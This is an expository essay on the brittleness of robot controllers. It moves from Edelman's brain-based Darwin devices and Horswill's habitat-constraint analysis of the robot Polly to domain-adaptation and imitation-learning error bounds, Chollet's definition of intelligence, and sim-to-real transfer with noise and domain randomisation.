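Re-entry is signalling back and forth between brain areas along many parallel connections. Edelman distinguished it from feedback, which corrects errors and can work through a single channel. Darwin III, a simulated creature with one eye and a jointed arm, illustrates the purpose of re-entry. It had two recognition networks, Darwin and Wallace, named after the discoverers of natural selection. The Darwin network responded to the particular lines that the eye saw, while the Wallace network responded to the arm's movements as it traced an object's outline. Wallace was largely insensitive to the length and direction of lines, so it responded similarly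 to a whole family of shapes.

When the creature meets a tall letter A and then a squat one, Darwin's responses differ, but Wallace's are nearly identical. Signals from Wallace influence which of Darwin's connections grow stronger, so with repetition Darwin's responses to the two letters become more alike. Reeke and Edelman found that the Darwin network could generalise to new shapes only with input from Wallace. Nobody had labelled the shapes, but the designers had decided what Wallace would ignore.

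The last element, the value system, signals which events matter and so guides changes in the connections. Krichmar and Röhrbein (2013), in *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, describe such a system as a basic assumption about what is good and bad for an agent. One of Darwin III's values was that seeing is better than not seeing. Whenever an object stimulated the centre of its retina, the connections that had just been active grew stronger. The eye moved at random at first but gradually came to jump to objects and follow them. Edelman reported that without the value networks, Darwin III never developed consistent behaviour.

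### From Darwin III to NOMAD

Edelman's group gave Darwin III eight trials with each of 55 objects. It sorted them into two classes, flailing its arm at the striped, bumpy objects but not at the rest. Edelman acknowledged that his group's choices in designing the network and its objects could inadvertently have biased the result. Jeffrey Krichmar, who later worked on the devices at Edelman's Neurosciences Institute, raised a similar concern in *Machine psychology*, warning that modellers may bias a model without noticing when they simplify a simulated environment or leave out details.

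Edelman's solution was to have a simulated nervous system, Darwin IV, control a physical robot in a real room by radio. The robot, NOMAD, was about a metre high and had wheels, a camera and a magnetic snout. It learned to follow a randomly moving light, and to collect coloured blocks and bring them to a home position. After touching a number of blocks with its electrically conductive snout, it could also sort them by how much light they reflected.

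The sorting worked wherever the experimenters put the blocks, so the test covered new positions. The sorting stopped if they cut or interfered with the value circuits. Edelman's 1993 review gives no success rates for NOMAD and describes no trials in a second room or with other kinds of object. Testing in a real room avoids the errors of a simulation, but the designers can still choose a very simple room.

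### Darwin VII and the blocks

Edelman called later machines of this kind brain-based devices. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007) describes two of them in detail. The first, Darwin VII, had about 20,000 simulated units with 450,000 connections between them. Each unit stood for the average activity of roughly 100 real neurons. The robot carried a camera, two microphones and a gripper, and moved around an enclosure with black cloth walls and a black plastic floor. Inside were six-centimetre metal cubes with either stripes or white blobs on top.

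The gripper could "taste" a block by measuring how well it conducted electricity. The experimenters made striped blocks conduct well, which counted as a good taste, and blocks with blobs conduct badly. Each kind of block also played its own tone when the robot came near and shone its flashlight on the block.

Edelman's supplement to the paper explains how the robot learned. At first, only taste could make it respond. It drove up to a block that stood out against the floor, gripped it and tasted it by measuring its conductivity. A good taste triggered an approach response and a bad taste an avoidance response. The taste also activated the value system for nine cycles of the simulation, or a little under two seconds. During that time, connections from the units that recognised sights and sounds to the units that triggered responses could change. A connection grew stronger if the receiving unit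 was very active and weaker if only slightly active. After enough encounters, the sight of a striped block could trigger the approach response before the gripper had touched anything.

Edelman's group trained seven versions of Darwin VII, which had the same body and general anatomy but random differences in their detailed wiring. After ten encounters with each kind of block, the machines responded correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Each version developed its own pattern of activity in response to stripes. This supports one part of Edelman's theory, since the machines worked despite differences in fine wiring that would ruin a conventional computer.

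Edelman's group also swapped the tastes, so that the pattern that had gone with a good taste now went with a bad one. Edelman reported learning after such a switch, which psychologists call reversal learning. Such learning is an advantage over a fixed rule such as "grip striped blocks", which would stay wrong until someone rewrote it.

Reversal learning shows that a machine can recover from a change, not that it can withstand one. Immediately after the swap, a well-trained Darwin VII should get almost every block wrong, so the important measure is how quickly it recovers. Edelman's paper gives no figures for this. Recovery is also difficult because a robot that backs away from blobs doesn't taste them. It can learn that they have become good only if it sometimes grips one by mistake or someone puts one in its gripper.

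The 2007 account describes no tests with unfamiliar patterns, different lighting or another room. In 1993 Edelman had cited experiments on a much more demanding kind of generalisation, in which pigeons saw a few photographs of, say, fish and then responded correctly to many new ones. A comparable test for Darwin VII might have used wavy, broken or diagonal stripes.

### Darwin X and the hidden platform

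Darwin X was a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain animals need to remember places and sequences of events. The model had about 90,000 units and 1.4 million connections. Krichmar, Nitz and colleagues built it to study the neural activity behind complex behaviour, not to test how well a robot copes with change (*Characterizing functional hippocampal pathways in a brain-based device*, 2005).

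The task was a dry version of one that researchers give to rats, in which the animal swims around a tank of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. Darwin X explored a black 16-by-14-foot enclosure with strips of coloured paper on the walls. The platform was a two-foot circle of reflective black paper that covered about 1.4 per cent of the black floor. The camera could not detect it, but an infrared sensor responded when the robot was over it.

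About every eight seconds, Darwin X stopped to choose a new direction. It looked left, straight ahead and right, and recorded the average activity *M* of its motor area for each direction. The probability of choosing a direction was proportional to e⁴⁰ᴹ. If the three values were equal, it chose each direction a third of the time. With values of 0.15 on the left, 0.10 ahead and 0.05 on the right, for example, it would go left about 87 per cent of the time, ahead about 12 per cent and right less than 2 per cent. As it learned, the differences between the values grew and it wandered less.

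The robot learned which places led to the platform. At first, its value system responded only to reaching the platform or hitting a wall. At each learning step, the connections that had contributed to the robot's movement grew stronger if the value system was more active than it had been about two and a half seconds earlier, and weaker if it was less active. Places near the platform came to activate the value system, then places from which the robot could reach those, and so on back towards the starting positions.

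This procedure for choosing actions is a form of temporal difference learning, a standard method that AI researchers already used to train programs by reward. In 1988, Reeke and Edelman presented their theory as a way to explain categories without "reinforced learning". Darwin X departs from this only partly, because many connections within its simulated hippocampus changed without any signal from the value system.

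Nine versions of Darwin X each completed 16 trials. The median time to find the platform fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 seconds in the last four. When the group removed the platform, a trained Darwin X searched mainly in the area where it had been, as a trained rat does. This showed that the robot remembered the place rather than detecting the platform from a distance. Edelman did not report how much of its time the robot spent in that area.

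Edelman also wrote that after eight to ten attempts, the robot went directly to the platform from any starting point. According to the supplement, there were four starting points, and the robot had used all of them in every round of training. Darwin X might well have managed from a fifth, since it had already wandered across much of the floor, but that would have been a new test. Edelman did not describe trials in which someone moved the paper strips, changed the lighting or put the robot in another room. Fleischer, Gally and colleagues (2007), in *Retrospective and prospective responses arising in a modeled hippocampus during maze navigation*, also varied the starting point when they tested a successor, Darwin XI, which approached a goal from different arms of a cross-shaped maze.

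Because the simulation recorded every unit, Edelman's group could trace what had caused a particular motor signal. They found a very large number of pathways that could make the same unit fire, which is what Edelman meant by degeneracy. This might let the network lose performance gradually rather than fail outright if some of its units failed. It would help much less if a change in the room affected the input to every pathway, such as someone taking down all the coloured paper.

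### The Segway soccer matches

The most public test of Edelman's approach was a robot soccer competition in Atlanta in 2005. At the suggestion of DARPA, the US military's research agency, his group built a robot on a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle. It had a camera, a laser range-finder and a device for catching and kicking the ball, and it played alongside a human teammate. A simulated nervous system guided its movements, but ordinary programs handled some of its reflexes, so Edelman called it a hybrid. His team won all five games against Carnegie Mellon University, whose Segway robot used conventional AI.

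If the teams had been equally good and the games independent, the chance of Edelman's team winning all five would have been 1 in 32, so his team was probably the better one. Edelman attributed the wins largely to what his robot had learned before the games, but the sensors, the kicking device, the programmed reflexes or the human player could also explain them. A better test would have compared the same robot and teammate with the learned part switched on and off. Edelman also did not describe any difference between the conditions in which the robot learned and those in which it played, so the wins are not evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

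### Whether the designers put the categories back in

Edelman objected that in AI the programmer supplies the categories, but his own group also built a good deal into its robots. Darwin VII's first visual units responded to blobs, short horizontal lines and short vertical lines. The blocks had either blobs or stripes, and the stripes could appear horizontal or vertical. The two kinds of block gave out tones of 3.3 and 3.9 kilohertz, and the units in the robot's simulated ears responded best to frequencies between 2.9 and 4.2 kilohertz. Darwin X had filters for red, green, yellow and blue and for vertical edges of four widths, and its landmarks were strips of coloured paper of different widths.

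Seth, Nitz and colleagues wrote in *Spatial navigation and causal analysis in a brain-based device* that Darwin X's representations of place emerged "with only minimal assumptions about the environmental inputs". This is reasonable about where the landmarks were, because nobody told the robot how the strips were arranged. It is less convincing about what kind of landmarks there would be, because the filters would have detected much less in a room whose only landmarks were smells or horizontal mouldings.

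In biological terms, it would be unfair to call the experiments circular just because the machines began with some equipment, since no animal starts with a blank nervous system. A frog's eye, for example, is tuned to certain features. Reeke and Edelman compared their choice of feature detectors to the specialised sense organs that each species evolves. They described themselves as "acting as external agents of 'evolution'" when they decided what would count as valuable for their machines.

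This answer implies that the machines will be brittle, however. Evolution fits an animal to a habitat, and designers who take over evolution's role also fit a machine, including its value system, to a habitat. A robot that values anything conductive will do well among Darwin VII's blocks, but in a workshop it might try to collect bare electrical wires. It could learn which sights predict a conductive object, but it has no way to learn that conductivity is the wrong thing to value.

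The machines learned something nobody had built in. Before training, the connections from Darwin VII's visual units to its two responses were too weak to trigger either one, and the robot picked up both kinds of block equally often. Experience determined which connections grew strong, and the robot could learn the opposite link when the tastes changed. Its designers supplied the features, the two responses and the standard of success, and the robot learned which features should lead to which response. This is more than MYCIN or Shakey could do, but much less than dividing an unlabelled world into categories.

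### What a robot model can and cannot show

Webb's most important warning for Edelman's work, in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (2001), is that two systems can behave in the same way for different reasons. Darwin X searched like a rat, and some of its units became active in particular places, as cells in a rat's hippocampus do. But a robot with a conventional map and planner could also return to where the platform had been. The similar internal activity makes Edelman's explanation more credible than behaviour alone would, but it does not prove that rats learn by selection among circuits. Reeke and Edelman accepted this in 1988, writing that their models could show only that the theory was consistent, and that evidence about real brains had to come from experiments on those brains.

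Webb also argued that researchers cannot assume that a model is general, though general principles may emerge from the study of specific cases. By this standard, Darwin VII's narrow habitat is acceptable, because a model of how an animal learns to link a sight with a taste needs only a sight and a taste. But the experiment does not show that brain-like machines avoid the brittleness of AI programs, because it did not test Darwin VII under changed conditions.

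Clancey complained about Edelman's tone but was hopeful about his work. He valued the idea that a nervous system can finely adjust its movements as it acts, without first describing them in words or symbols, and he was tempted to predict that designs like Darwin III would come to dominate neural network research. He also noted that Edelman had not begun to connect his model of the brain with existing models of reading, problem solving and understanding. The Darwin machines therefore offer little direct evidence about general intelligence either way.

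### Edelman and Brooks compared

Brooks and Edelman both insisted on real bodies and distrusted symbols that a programmer had chosen, but Brooks relied on engineers to design and test each layer, while Edelman relied on learning. Edelman's machines could therefore adjust to some changes that would have required reprogramming a robot like Herbert. If full drinks cans became worth collecting instead of empty ones, someone would have had to rewrite Herbert's rules. A robot like Darwin VII could learn the difference if its sensors could detect it and its value system responded to it.

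Darwin VII learned when to use two responses it already had, but, like Brooks's robots, it did not learn new behaviours. Darwin III came closer to doing so. It started with uncoordinated movements and learned to reach for objects with a four-jointed arm, but only in simulation.

Brooks's robots ran in more varied surroundings than Edelman's. They moved through offices where people were working, whereas Darwin VII's black enclosure and marked blocks were more like Shakey's rooms. Edelman's group published learning curves and repeated its experiments with several versions of each machine; Brooks's surveys included neither. The two bodies of evidence cannot be combined, because no one carefully measured the performance of the robots that met varied conditions.

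Edelman's machines also needed much more equipment. His supplement describes a cluster of up to 12 desktop computers that communicated with the robot by radio and updated the simulation about five times a second. Krichmar (2018) recalled in *Neurorobotics* that while he concentrated on the science, he depended heavily on the institute's engineer, Jim Snook, to keep the machines running.

By 2007 Edelman had stopped presenting brain-based devices as a complete replacement for programmed robots and expected practical machines to combine the two, as the Segway robot had. Krichmar later moved further towards Brooks's approach. In *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* (2022), Krichmar and Hwu recommend fast reactions that rely on the body and often bypass the central nervous system, together with lifelong learning, value signals and the ability to predict outcomes.

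## How dependence on an environment can be analysed formally

In the early 1990s Ian Horswill, one of Brooks's doctoral students at MIT, developed a method for predicting which changes in the environment would stop a machine from working, which neither Brooks nor Edelman had done. He made "habitat" a technical term and treated a robot's dependence on its habitat as something an engineer can derive, write down and check.

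### Deriving a cheap mechanism from a general one

Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* defines an agent's habitat as the set of environments in which it works. This differs slightly from the set of environments it was built for. A robot built for offices may also work in hospitals, and it may fail in some offices. By this definition, no machine fails inside its habitat, so the useful task is to find the habitat's limits.

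His method starts from a general mechanism *g*, which may be imaginary. The engineer names a constraint, meaning a property that some environments have and others lack, and finds a cheaper mechanism that behaves identically wherever the constraint holds. Repeating this step produces a chain that leads from *g* to the specialised mechanism *s*. If the steps rely on constraints C₁ to Cₙ, and H stands for a habitat, then

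H(*s*) ⊇ H(*g*) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

In words, the specialised mechanism *s* works in every environment where *g* works and all the constraints hold. It may also work in some environments that break a constraint, because a constraint can be stricter than necessary. A broken constraint is therefore a sign that *s* may fail, but not proof that it will.

Horswill's main example is a robot that has to turn towards whichever side has more clear floor. A fairly general solution uses two cameras, calculates distances from the shift between their pictures, as the Stanford Cart's program did, and finds the clear parts of the floor. The carpet in the MIT AI Laboratory was too plain for this method, as blank cardboard had been for the Cart. A stereo program can handle this by assuming that blank areas are flat, which is true of office floors but would be disastrous at the top of a blank cliff. Horswill concluded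 that "truly general systems are extremely rare", and that engineers overlook such assumptions, perhaps because they unconsciously choose test data that fit them.

Three substitutions turn the stereo program into one that needs much less computation. First, any measure that increases with distance can replace distance itself, because the robot only compares left with right. Second, height in the picture can serve as that measure, because more distant objects on a flat floor appear higher. This substitution relies on the ground-plane constraint, which requires every obstacle to rest on the floor without overhanging the area it touches. A pyramid balanced on its point would violate the constraint. Third, a texture detector can replace an obstacle detector if the floor is plain and the obstacles are not. Horswill called this condition the background-texture constraint, and his formal version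 also requires even lighting.

The resulting program is very short. It starts at the bottom of each column of the picture, moves up until it reaches a textured pixel, and counts the pixels it has passed. The robot then turns towards the side with the higher counts.

Writing out the chain shows which constraint allows each saving. In a building with a boldly patterned carpet, only the last substitution fails, so an engineer could replace the texture detector with a colour detector and keep everything else. A team taking its robot out of Brooks's room with matt walls could use a similar list to see which parts it could keep.

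### Polly on its own floor and elsewhere

Horswill applied the method to Polly, a robot that patrolled the corridors of the laboratory's seventh floor and offered tours to anyone who stood in front of it. Visitors accepted by waving a foot, because the camera pointed at the floor and saw only their legs. *Specialization of Perceptual Processes* (Horswill, 1994) reports that Polly had given more than a hundred tours by the spring of 1993. Its basic navigation program ran for several hundred hours while people rearranged the furniture, shampooed the carpets and replaced the lighting, although Horswill sometimes had to modify it slightly to handle these changes.

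Horswill also took Polly to other floors and to Brown University. He changed no settings, but switched off the part of the program that needed a map. In his own building, the robot followed corridors and avoided obstacles on every floor except the ninth and the basement, which had shiny linoleum tiles. The tiles reflected the ceiling lamps, and the program treated the reflections as obstacles. Because the reflections moved with the robot, one that appeared close enough could cause the robot to back into a wall. At Brown, Polly did well where there was enough light. In darker areas the camera missed the faint edges between walls and carpet, and the robot sometimes drove into the walls. Horswill wrote that he did not dare test Polly at a downward staircase there.

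Polly sometimes failed in the environment it was built for, too. Morning sun from office doors saturated the camera and stopped the robot until someone closed the doors. After dimmer lamps replaced the old ones, the robot veered away from a dark patch in a corridor, lost sight of the right-hand wall, and turned as if it had reached the lift lobby.

The analysis explains why most of these failures happen and whether they lead to unnecessary avoidance or to collisions. Reflections put markings on a floor that should be plain, and sunbeams make the lighting uneven, so both break the background-texture constraint. Because the program treats anything unusual on the floor as an obstacle, the robot stops or turns away unnecessarily. The faint walls at Brown break the same constraint, but there the program treats an obstacle with no visible edge as floor, which leads to collisions.

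It is less clear how well the method predicts failures. Horswill presented it as a way to analyse existing robots, and the list of constraints is only as complete as the engineer's understanding of the robot. He also declined to give general failure rates, arguing that there were too many variables for controlled experiments. His report therefore explains why Polly failed, but not how steeply its performance fell as, for example, the light dimmed.

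The kitchen is a partial exception, because Polly recognised it by comparing the camera picture with a stored one, whereas it recognised most landmarks from simple features such as a left turn. Horswill reported in *Polly* that this comparison worked in all ten trials when the robot was heading east and in eight of ten when it was heading west. After someone moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway, westward recognition failed completely. Horswill did not say how many trials he ran after the change, but this is still one of the clearest examples of brittleness from the period, because he reported both a baseline and the small, specific change that preceded the total failure.

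### An obstacle that does not touch the floor

Breaking the ground-plane constraint is more dangerous than a reflection, because it makes a robot overestimate distance. Suppose a camera is at height *h* above a flat floor, and a point appears at an angle θ below the horizon. If the point is on the floor, its distance is *h*/tan θ. Now suppose the point is really on the edge of a table top, at height *b* and true distance *D*. The edge is only *h* − *b* below the camera, so tan θ = (*h* − *b*)/*D*, and the robot's reading is

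*h*/tan θ = *hD*/(*h* − *b*)

If the camera is 0.5 metres high and the table edge is 0.25 metres high, the robot reads double the true distance as it approaches. It reads 2 metres when the table is 1 metre away, and 1 metre when the table is half a metre away.

Even a simple comparison between left and right can go wrong. If that table is on the left and a box stands on the floor 1.5 metres away on the right, the robot reads 2 metres on the left and 1.5 on the right, so it turns towards the table.

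The error in the distance reading grows smoothly with the height of the edge. An edge 5 centimetres above the floor makes the reading about 11 per cent too long, and an edge at 45 centimetres makes it ten times the true distance. Suppose the robot stops when its reading falls to half a metre, and its bumper is 20 centimetres in front of the camera. If the edge is at 30 centimetres, the true distance is then 20 centimetres, so the robot just stops in time. It hits any edge between that height and the height of the camera. The outcome therefore switches from a safe stop to a collision within a few millimetres of edge height. The robot would seem to degrade gracefully at first if a tester recorded distance errors, but it would seem brittle if the tester recorded collisions.

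### A bound for learned systems

Horswill could list Polly's constraints because he had designed the program around them. Nobody writes such a list for a learned system. The system comes to rely on whatever regularities in its training data help with the task, and these remain implicit in the numbers that make up the network. Learning theorists instead compare the training data with the new data statistically.

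A central result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, for example about whether a patch of floor is clear. The training data come from a source domain, such as daytime pictures, and the classifier then has to work in a target domain, such as pictures taken at night. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *c* that the learning method could choose satisfies

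εₜ(*c*) ≤ εₛ(*c*) + ½*d̂* + 4√[(2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m*] + λ

The terms have the following meanings:

- εₜ(*c*) is the classifier's error rate in the target domain, and εₛ(*c*) is its error rate in the source domain.
- *d̂* measures how much the two domains differ for this kind of classifier. Any two classifiers that the method could choose will disagree on some fraction of the daytime pictures and some fraction of the night pictures. *d̂* is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair, as estimated from samples.
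- The square-root term allows for errors in that estimate. Here *m* is the number of unlabelled pictures from each domain, and δ is the probability that unlucky samples make the guarantee fail. The VC dimension, *v*, measures how flexible the classifiers are. It is the largest number of pictures for which they can produce every possible combination of answers.
- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this kind could achieve.

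If the source error is 2 per cent, half of *d̂* is 0.10, λ is 0.03 and the samples are very large, the target error can be at most about 15 per cent.

Edelman's experiment with Darwin VII shows why λ matters. When his group swapped the tastes of the blocks, the blocks looked the same as before, so *d̂* would have been about zero. But any fixed rule that was right about a block before the swap was wrong about it afterwards, so the two error rates of every such rule add up to 1, and λ is 1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that eliminating the divergence between two domains may not be enough for a classifier to adapt. Before sending a robot to a new building, a team could photograph the building and estimate how much the pictures differ from its training data. To estimate λ, the team would usually also need someone to label some of the new pictures.

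The ceiling is often too high to be useful. With a VC dimension of only 10, samples of 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 0.57, which is higher than the error rate of tossing a coin. A million pictures would reduce it to about 0.07, but large neural networks have a much higher VC dimension. For them, the theorem is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for calculating a ceiling. Unlike Horswill's derivation, it also cannot show which property of the new building is causing trouble.

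### Errors that carry a policy out of its habitat

Ben-David and colleagues' theorem assumes that the target domain is given, but a robot's movements partly determine what its camera records next. A single error can therefore lead to unfamiliar images even if nobody has changed the room.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem for policies that copy an expert's demonstrations. Suppose a task lasts *T* steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered. The policy's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most ε*T*². The chance that the policy makes any mistake is at most ε*T*. Its first mistake may lead to situations that never occurred in the demonstrations, where it may get every remaining step wrong, up to *T* of them.

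A policy can do better if it is also trained on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy takes control, the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reaches, and the next policy is trained on all the data collected so far. If a policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches, its total loss over *T* steps exceeds the expert's by at most *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

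With ε = 0.001, *T* = 50 and *u* = 1, the ceiling is 2.5 for the policy that only copies and 0.05 for the one that also learns from its mistakes. This comparison slightly overstates the second policy's advantage, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve in the more varied situations that a learner gets itself into. The advantage also depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. A gripper that misses a cup by a centimetre can try again, so *u* is small. If it knocks the cup off the table, even an expert cannot finish the task, so *u* may be close to 50, which would raise the second ceiling to about 2.5 as well.

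These figures are ceilings on how much a policy can lose and don't predict how much it will lose. Ross and colleagues note that the quadratic ceiling is tight, meaning that on some tasks a policy does lose that much. On another task, a policy with the same ceiling might lose almost nothing because small errors correct themselves.

Later results depend heavily on their assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the loss of a policy that only copies an expert can grow linearly, rather than quadratically, with the length of the task. This holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, one policy handles every step, and training uses a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to the expert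 did not grow with the length of the task once they had scaled the rewards to allow for length.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about robots' continuous movements. They proved that, for some systems, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an error of one millimetre that grows by 10 per cent a step reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and almost 14 metres after 100. Exponential growth can occur even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. The demonstrations may fit two different systems equally well, and a policy that imitates the expert closely enough for one can destabilise the other. In a simulation of a system designed to be hard in this way, sending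 no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

The two results are compatible. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires a policy that can match the expert's choices exactly most of the time, which is feasible when the choice is between a few buttons but not when it is a joint angle with infinitely many possible values. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that difficult systems exist, but did not show that a typical kitchen robot is one. They also found ways to reduce the problem, such as committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or collecting more varied demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pursues both remedies, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth in errors. Experiments are needed to determine how much worse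 a particular policy performs in an altered room.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The bounds all concern performance on a fixed task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that such performance is a poor measure of intelligence. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. The inference fails for a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has met before, the knowledge it started with and how much experience it needed.

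Suppose two robots learn to fold towels correctly nine times out of ten, one from 20 demonstrations and the other from 20,000. The first seems to have learned the same skill far more efficiently. But if its developers programmed in a detailed model of how cloth bends beforehand, some of the credit belongs to them.

Chollet made a related distinction between system-centric generalisation, in which a system handles situations it has not met before, and developer-aware generalisation, in which its developer has not met them either. Polly had a special rule for ignoring carpet boundaries that lay straight across its path, so the first one it crossed was new to the robot but not to Horswill. The shiny tiles on the ninth floor were a better test of developer-aware generalisation, and Polly failed to cope with them.

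This makes Brooks's complaint that researchers did the abstraction themselves more precise, and it shows why robustness in a familiar setting is weak evidence of generality. Chollet used "robustness" to mean handling new examples of a known kind, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs, and "flexibility" to mean coping with a broad range of situations the developers could not have foreseen, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The distinction is harder to apply to a model trained on a large part of the internet, because its developers cannot easily tell which situations the data already covered.

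One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The study of brittleness needs only this weaker claim. A robot whose success rate falls from 95 to 30 per cent in a new kitchen and returns to 90 after ten examples is more brittle than one that falls from 95 to 60 and stays there, but much better at learning. A single score taken on the first day would miss this difference in learning.

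### Whether every intelligence is specialised

One reply to all these criticisms is that they hold machines to a standard no living thing meets. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are truly general and argue that AI should specialise. They propose aiming for systems that can learn to outperform people at any important human task and can also take on tasks that people cannot do. Chollet had already conceded part of this when he called human intelligence general only in a limited sense, across the range of tasks found in human experience.

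Animal behaviour strongly supports the reply. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually over the sea. Where street lamps stand behind the beach, many crawl inland and die. Mayflies find water by the way its surface polarises light, and some lay their eggs on asphalt roads, which polarise light in a similar way. Biologists call such cases evolutionary traps. A cue that used to lead an animal to the right choice now leads it to a harmful one, because the environment has changed faster than the species has.

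Horswill's method describes these traps well. He imagined an animal that detects other animals by treating anything that moves as one of them, which works as long as nothing else moves. Mayflies similarly rely on a simple test for water that works as long as only water passes it. The road and the pond may hardly differ in a mayfly's Merkwelt, or perceived world. Natural selection has tested these animals far more thoroughly than any laboratory has tested a robot, but they can still fail when they encounter a few lamps or a strip of asphalt.

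The traps therefore show that brittleness is not unique to machines, but not that every intelligence is equally brittle, because some animals can learn to escape them. A turtle hatchling crawls to the sea only once, and many adult mayflies live no more than a day, so neither has much chance to correct the mistake. People also rely on cues that fail in new surroundings. In thick cloud, a pilot relying on the inner ear cannot tell a long, steady turn from level flight. But people discovered the problem, built instruments that do not depend on the inner ear, and trained pilots to trust the instruments over their own sensations.

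A system is specialised if its habitat is small, and brittle if a small change that takes it outside that habitat makes it fail at the same task. A dishwasher that cannot iron shirts is merely specialised, but one that left plates dirty whenever someone loaded them facing the other way would be brittle. Polly's inability to climb stairs was ordinary specialisation, but its failure to recognise the kitchen after someone moved the water bottles was brittleness.

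How much harm brittleness does also depends on whether a system can detect that it has left its habitat. Polly couldn't, and when it was badly lost, one part of its program could keep turning it one way while another kept turning it back. Horswill thought it would benefit from being able to notice that it was lost. A robot that stopped and called for help when it was lost would have had the same habitat as Polly, but would have been much safer to use near the edge of that habitat.

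## Controlled experiments on robot controllers in altered conditions

The bounds for learned policies give only the maximum loss in altered conditions, so researchers measure the actual loss by experiment, mainly with two designs. In one, they train a controller in simulation and then run it on a real robot, which changes almost everything about its surroundings at once. In the other, they test a trained controller after changing a single condition, such as the position of a camera, while keeping the task the same.

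### Evolved controllers and simulated noise

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex began to evolve robot controllers instead of designing them by hand. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) argued that hand design would become prohibitively difficult as robots did more, because their behaviours would interfere with one another, a problem Brooks's group also faced. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of random neural networks, scores each one by how well it controls a robot, and combines the best into a new generation with some random changes. Every network in every generation had to be tested, so they proposed running most of the early trials in simulation.

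Brooks doubted that controllers evolved in simulation would work on real robots. Evolution favours whatever scores well, and a network can score well by exploiting a mistake in the simulator. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether evolved networks would transfer to the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors. They built a simulator from measurements of the real robot and evolved networks in it to avoid obstacles or approach a light, with different amounts of random noise in different runs. They then loaded the networks onto the robot.

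The robot's real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour closely when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise, and less well otherwise. For example, a network that evolved without noise could rely on two sensors giving exactly equal readings, which hardly ever happens on a real robot. A network that evolved with too much noise could rely on the noise to shake the robot out of a corner. Because the experiment varied the noise and kept the robot and the tasks the same, it gives better evidence about the cause of a loss in performance than most demonstrations of the period.

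*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* collects the standard advice of the 1990s, which was to base the simulator on data from a real robot, add noise to the simulated sensors and motors, and calibrate the simulator with tests on the real machine. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, warned that the successes so far involved only simple interactions between robot and surroundings. Even low-resolution vision made a simulator hard to build and slow to run. The Sussex group therefore evolved its robots with vision in the real world. Its robot was a cylinder 15 centimetres wide, hung from an overhead frame, with a camera that looked into a rotating mirror. This design let trials run for long periods without tangling the cables.

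Jakobi later avoided much of this work by using what he called a minimal simulation. He modelled only the features of the world that the task required and varied everything else at random. The evolved controller could not depend on details that kept changing, so their accuracy mattered much less.

### Domain randomisation and the Rubik's Cube

Engineers now use a similar idea, domain randomisation, to train much larger networks. They first list the properties of the simulator that may differ from reality, such as friction, the weight of an object, the strength of the motors, delays and the colour of the light. They choose a range for each property. At the start of every simulated attempt, the program draws a value from each range, and a single policy practises on all the resulting worlds. If ξ is one complete set of values, *P* is the distribution from which the program draws it, and *R*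 is the reward that a policy π earns in that world, training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

maximise over π: E[*R*(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from *P*

The engineers then run the policy on the real robot. If the real friction, weight and so on fall within the ranges, the real robot and its surroundings are another variant.

Suppose a table's true coefficient of friction is 0.7. A policy trained only at 0.5 may push a box too gently, whereas one trained across the range from 0.3 to 1.0 has to learn either a push that works throughout the range or a way to estimate the friction from how the box moves. Choosing ranges that contain all the true values becomes harder as the number of properties grows. If each of 20 ranges has an independent 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the chance that all 20 do is only about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Very wide ranges would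 solve this, but they can make the task too hard to learn.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) dealt with that trade-off by widening the ranges automatically. Training began in a single simulated world. The program extended a range when the policy did well at its edge and narrowed it when the policy did badly. A conventional algorithm chose which faces of the cube to turn, and the neural network had to turn them with a humanlike hand.

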